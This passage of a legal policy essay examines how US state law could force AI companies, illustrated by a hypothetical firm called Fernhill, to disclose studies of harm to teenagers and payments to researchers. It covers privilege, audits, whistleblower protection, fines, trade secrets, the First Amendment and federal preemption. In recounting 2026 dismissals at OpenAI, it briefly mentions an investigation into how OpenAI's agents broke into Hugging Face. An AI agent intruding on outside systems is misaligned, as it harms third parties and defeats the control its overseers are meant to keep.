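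Fernhill might instead have its lawyers commission the research and then claim attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Meta's employees described a similar tactic. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers, not the underlying facts. A court could therefore make Fernhill reveal what had happened to the teenagers' mood in a study, even if Fernhill could keep its lawyer's opinion of that study secret.

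A related doctrine protects material that a company prepares for a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach, even though lawyers had overseen the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. A disclosure rule could follow the same reasoning and require the data from any registrable study, whoever commissioned it, while exempting legal advice. Experiments that experts run purely for a lawsuit would be the hardest to cover, and a chatbot company faces enough lawsuits to claim believably that a study was done for one.

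If the deadline depends on when a study finishes, Fernhill could also keep the study "preliminary" for years by adding participants. The rule could require the company to post what it has by a fixed date, say two years after the first teenager joins. Publishing early results can spoil a study still running, so an independent ethics board might grant extensions. The company would also have to post the data from any study it cancelled, with its reasons. Otherwise Fernhill could stop a study when the early figures looked bad and truthfully say that it had no final result.

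Heavy redaction would let Fernhill obey the rule and reveal almost nothing. California and New York let developers decide what to redact, on grounds listed in the law, and neither state's law sets up a routine check of whether the redactions were justified. A stronger rule would name facts that a company could never remove, such as the number of participants, the main outcome, the size of the effect and its margin of error. An official would compare a random sample of published reports with the originals. Studies of weapons would need an exception, because the result itself may be dangerous.

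Fernhill could also ask an Irish subsidiary to study Irish teenagers. A rule limited to research in California would miss this, but a rule about products that Californians use could cover research on those products anywhere, by any company in the same group. Both state laws already count affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, so there is precedent for looking beyond a single company. The Supreme Court gave states some room for such rules in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, though nearly all the farms were outside the state. Foreign privacy law might stop the subsidiary from exporting its data on individual teenagers, but it would rarely prevent the company from publishing averages.

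### What counts as a tie

Researchers have already written a broad definition of a tie to the AI industry. In 2026 Stefan Feuerriegel and colleagues published a reporting checklist in *Nature Human Behaviour* for behavioural research that uses large language models. Marks and Vollberg (2026) include a completed copy in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, a study of how models rate the feelings that go with winning and losing money.

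The checklist requires authors to declare any "funding, support, or other relevant relationships" with organisations that have a financial interest in language models, whether or not they think the research was affected. These organisations include technology companies that invest in AI as well as those that develop it. The checklist's examples of relationships are research funding, joint research, free computing or model access, present and past jobs, personal investments, and relatives who work for such a company.

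Marks declared his job at NatWest, a British bank, and said he had done the research in a personal capacity. Vollberg declared a Swiss public grant, which also paid the roughly $70 bill for using the models. They added that no AI company had supported the work. A cautious author would rather declare too much, even a job at a bank, which has no obvious financial interest in language models.

That caution does no harm in a checklist, because an author can explain the tie in a sentence, but a law with fines needs more precise terms. The checklist covers other projects "within the past years" without saying how many. It sets no minimum amount, so a researcher whose pension fund owns some Microsoft shares might have to declare them. Its examples do not mention travel, private data or money that passes through a foundation, though it says the list is incomplete. The draft law would also make the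 company do the reporting, and Fernhill has no way of knowing what shares its psychiatrist's husband owns.

| Tie | Way round the rule | Wording that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Free computing or private data | Fernhill values spare computing at zero | Report the amount of computing and the price other customers pay; describe any data that nobody can buy |
| Shares | The company pays in share options, or gives the shares to a spouse | Count options and gifts to the household; the recipient declares other direct holdings; leave out diversified funds |
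| Travel | A conference organiser buys the ticket with Fernhill's money | Count travel that the company pays for directly or through someone else |
| Grants through a foundation | The foundation pays in its own name | Count the grant if the company directs it or controls the foundation, or if company shares exceed a set part of the foundation's assets |

Existing law supplies some of this wording. The Sunshine Act's rules cover payments that a manufacturer causes a third party to make. Scientists with grants from the US Public Health Service must tell their universities about certain outside interests, generally those worth more than $5,000, and about much of their sponsored travel. If Fernhill gave the psychiatrist's laboratory 10,000 hours on a chip that other customers rent for $3 an hour, its report would show $30,000 in computing. The value of the chats can't be calculated this way,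 so the entry would have to describe them.

Foundations are the most difficult case, because a foundation can choose its own grantees and still depend on the company's success. A rule could apply to foundations with at least 10% of their assets invested in the company, though any such threshold is arbitrary. In the earlier example, it would cover the foundation with 60% of its money in Fernhill and leave out the one with 0.5%. The foundation would also have to file the report itself, since Fernhill might not know whom the foundation had paid.

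### Audits and matching

An auditor could look for unregistered studies by inspecting a random sample of Fernhill's internal projects. Suppose the company has 40 projects, three of which are mood studies that it should have registered. If the auditor examines ten, the chance of missing all three is

(30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) = 0.41.

The auditor therefore has a 59% chance of finding at least one of the three studies. Examining twenty projects raises the chance to 88%, close to the 90% at which a fine of about $6 million made nondisclosure unprofitable in the earlier example. The 59% and 88% figures hold only if all three studies appear on the list of projects and the auditor recognises them, so the audit depends as much on the company's records as on the sampling.

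Someone would have to check that companies comply. Guha and colleagues wrote that no American agency was well placed or equipped to audit AI, and that it is notoriously hard to ensure outside auditors are independent and accurate. New York has since opened an office for AI, but neither its law nor California's requires outside audits. Illinois will require them from 2028, but the auditors will check compliance with rules about catastrophic risk, so they would have no reason to look for mood studies.

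Matching records costs less than auditing. If Fernhill reports a payment and the psychiatrist declares no competing interests in their next paper, software can flag the mismatch. American tax collection shows how much this can help. The Internal Revenue Service estimated that people failed to report about 55% of income for which it got little or no information from anyone else, but only about 6% where banks and other payers reported most of it. Some of that gap reflects the kinds of income involved, since cash is easier to hide than interest on savings.

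Matching records reveals much less without a company's own reports, as Bak-Coleman and his co-authors found when they compared editors' CVs with public records. Studies also produce other records, so inspectors could compare Fernhill's registry entries with its ethics approvals, payments to recruitment firms and logs of who had searched users' chats. Two records from the same company can be wrong in the same way, so records held by universities and contractors would be more useful.

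### Insiders

Some studies would still go undisclosed, and only staff would know about them. In 2024 thirteen people, most of them current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking for protection if they spoke about AI's risks. They wrote that without effective government oversight, staff were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

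California's law gives some employees a strong position in court if they are dismissed after reporting a safety concern to a recipient the law covers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

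California's whistleblower protections leave out many people who might know about a hidden study. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to the bill removed contractors from the protections. The people who recruit participants and run tests are often contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' complaints that these amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

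California already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. If the law required companies to register their studies, that protection would also cover a Fernhill researcher who told the attorney general about an unregistered study.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed how much depends on whom an employee talks to. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

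OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers it had fired (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not disclose what they had done or connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. The company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

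The researchers gave their own accounts a week later. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor, believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

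In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site, and said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI instead named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November.

The public cannot tell which account is right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the company allows, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who annoy it. Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to keep confidential.

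The law probably would not have protected them, even if they described their motives accurately. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

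Bullock has a point, because a law that protected disclosures to any safety group would let an employee decide which strangers could see a company's secrets. But companies now give a few outside evaluators access under duties of confidentiality. A legislature could add those evaluators to the list of people staff may safely tell about a hidden study. Fernhill could still discipline a researcher who sent its security plans to an evaluator.

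### Fines against revenue

Lawmakers in California and New York cut the maximum fines in their laws before the laws took effect. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Morrison Foerster reports that New York made the same cut for a first violation and lowered its maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. California's failed 2024 bill would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $200 million of computing, those fines could have reached $20 million and $60 million.

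The EU's AI Act allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table compares these fines with the revenue of a developer that takes in $13 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI reportedly earned in 2025. The last column is for Fernhill, which has revenue of $1 billion and would lose $50 million if a bad result came out. It shows how likely discovery would have to be before hiding the result cost more, on average, than publishing it. These laws would not cover the mood studies, so the column shows only whether the fines are large enough.

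| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent for a developer with $13 billion in revenue | Chance of discovery needed to deter Fernhill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 40 minutes of revenue | 98% |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million per violation | 2 hours | 94% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | 11 days | 63% |

A fine of $1 million therefore deters Fernhill only if the company is almost certain to be caught. If the auditor examines ten projects and has a 59% chance of catching it, the fine would have to be about $35 million. A court might treat each hidden study as a separate violation, but tripling California's fine for three studies would still leave it far too small.

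Daily fines would add up faster. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a developer that fails to file its ownership statement, but that is only $365,000 a year. In either state, only the attorney general can sue for the larger fines, so a parent or rival researcher who found a violation could not enforce the law in court.

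Some companies will obey for other reasons. A finding that Fernhill had broken a safety law could frighten schools, investors and insurers more than the fine would. A legislature could also pay insiders for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If California paid 30% of its maximum fine, the reward would be $300,000, which may not tempt an engineer who would be risking a career and valuable shares.

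### Trade secrets

A company challenging the draft rule in court would probably argue that its studies are trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data about its pesticides, and objected to a law that let the agency publish the data and use it when judging other companies' products.

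The Court's answer depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing that data could be a taking. From 1978, companies knew from the law that the EPA might disclose their data, so Monsanto could no longer expect secrecy for data it chose to submit in return for permission to sell pesticides.

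Under *Monsanto*, the safest rule would apply only to future studies and set out its terms in advance. Fernhill's three unpublished studies would be the riskiest to demand, because the company had good reason to expect secrecy when it ran them. Even a rule for future studies would be less secure than the pesticide law, because Fernhill needs no licence to sell its chatbot and so would receive nothing comparable in exchange for disclosure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute about raisins, the Court refused to treat the ability to sell ordinary produce as a special benefit that the government could trade for a company's property.

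A court can strike down a state disclosure law for exposing trade secrets, as happened in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck the requirement down as a taking of the companies' property. The companies had guarded their recipes closely, the state offered no real protection for them, and the law covered every additive, whether or not it was harmful.

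A rule requiring Fernhill to disclose its training methods or the instructions that shape its chatbot's personality would resemble the Massachusetts law. Requiring it to disclose how much teenagers' mood fell would be different, because a rival could hardly use that information to build a chatbot. The safest rule under *Reilly* would therefore require companies to publish the methods and results of their studies of harm, with design details removed, and provide a process for deciding disputed redactions before publication. Disclosing payments raises fewer difficulties. Fernhill might prefer that rivals did not know whom it consults, but drug companies have published similar lists for more than a decade.

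### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits a government's power to make companies speak. Courts apply their most lenient test to laws that require a business to disclose simple facts about what it sells. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose that possibility. A state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

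A form with blanks for facts would be easier to defend under *Zauderer*. Fernhill would enter the number of teenagers studied, the questionnaire used, the average change in their scores and the margin of error, or the name of a psychiatrist it had paid and the amount. A compulsory warning that chatbots make teenagers unhappy would be much riskier legally. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer.

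In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the gentler test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. It also rejected a notice for unlicensed centres, partly because the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it and the wording could drown out a centre's own message. The safest rule after *NIFLA* would cover only the company's own products and payments, rest on documented harm, and put the information in a registry, not in Fernhill's advertisements.

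The case closest to AI is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied its strictest test because the requirement made companies express views on contested political subjects, and it held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The judges suggested that a narrower law might require companies to say whether they moderate certain kinds of content without having to define them. California later agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

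A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their products could expose children to harmful content. The businesses had to give the reports only to the attorney general, so keeping reports confidential does not remove the problem. Given these two cases, the rule should require Fernhill to disclose existing studies and measurements. If it required the company to explain whether its chatbot was bad for children, Fernhill could argue that the state was making it publish an opinion against itself.

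That is a problem for proposals that would force companies to investigate as well as report. A law could specify the questionnaire, the sample and the length of the study, and leave the conclusions to readers. This would be easier to defend than an order to "assess harm to children", but courts have not settled how much a state can require.

In 2026 a court considered both trade secrets and compelled speech in a dispute about AI. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. In March a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and a law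 that demanded full data instead of a summary would give a company more to object to. Still, it suggests that a developer must identify the secret it would lose, and that courts will not assume that every transparency law resembles the one in *X Corp.*

### Federal attempts to override state law

Even if a state rule survived all of these challenges, a valid federal law that conflicted with it could override it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to block enforcement that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

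President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court to block those laws or use a power they already have.

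The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that has contested each federal move since then, goes further, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That is right about the president acting alone but too broad about agencies, whose rules can override state law if Congress has given them power over the subject. Courts would have to decide whether Congress has done so for AI.

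Congress could settle the matter with a statute. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would override state laws related to AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Congress had not passed an override by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

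The wording of a state rule could decide whether it survived an override like the one in the June draft. A law requiring developers to publish the tests they run while building a model would almost certainly count as a law about AI development. A requirement to publish studies of how a finished chatbot affects its users looks more like ordinary consumer protection, and a register of payments to doctors has little to do with building AI. Rules about children may be safer still, because the executive order called for a proposal to Congress that would override many state AI laws but spare otherwise lawful child safety protections. A state that wanted Fernhill's mood studies published would therefore do better to require it in a law about products for minors than in one about advanced AI models.
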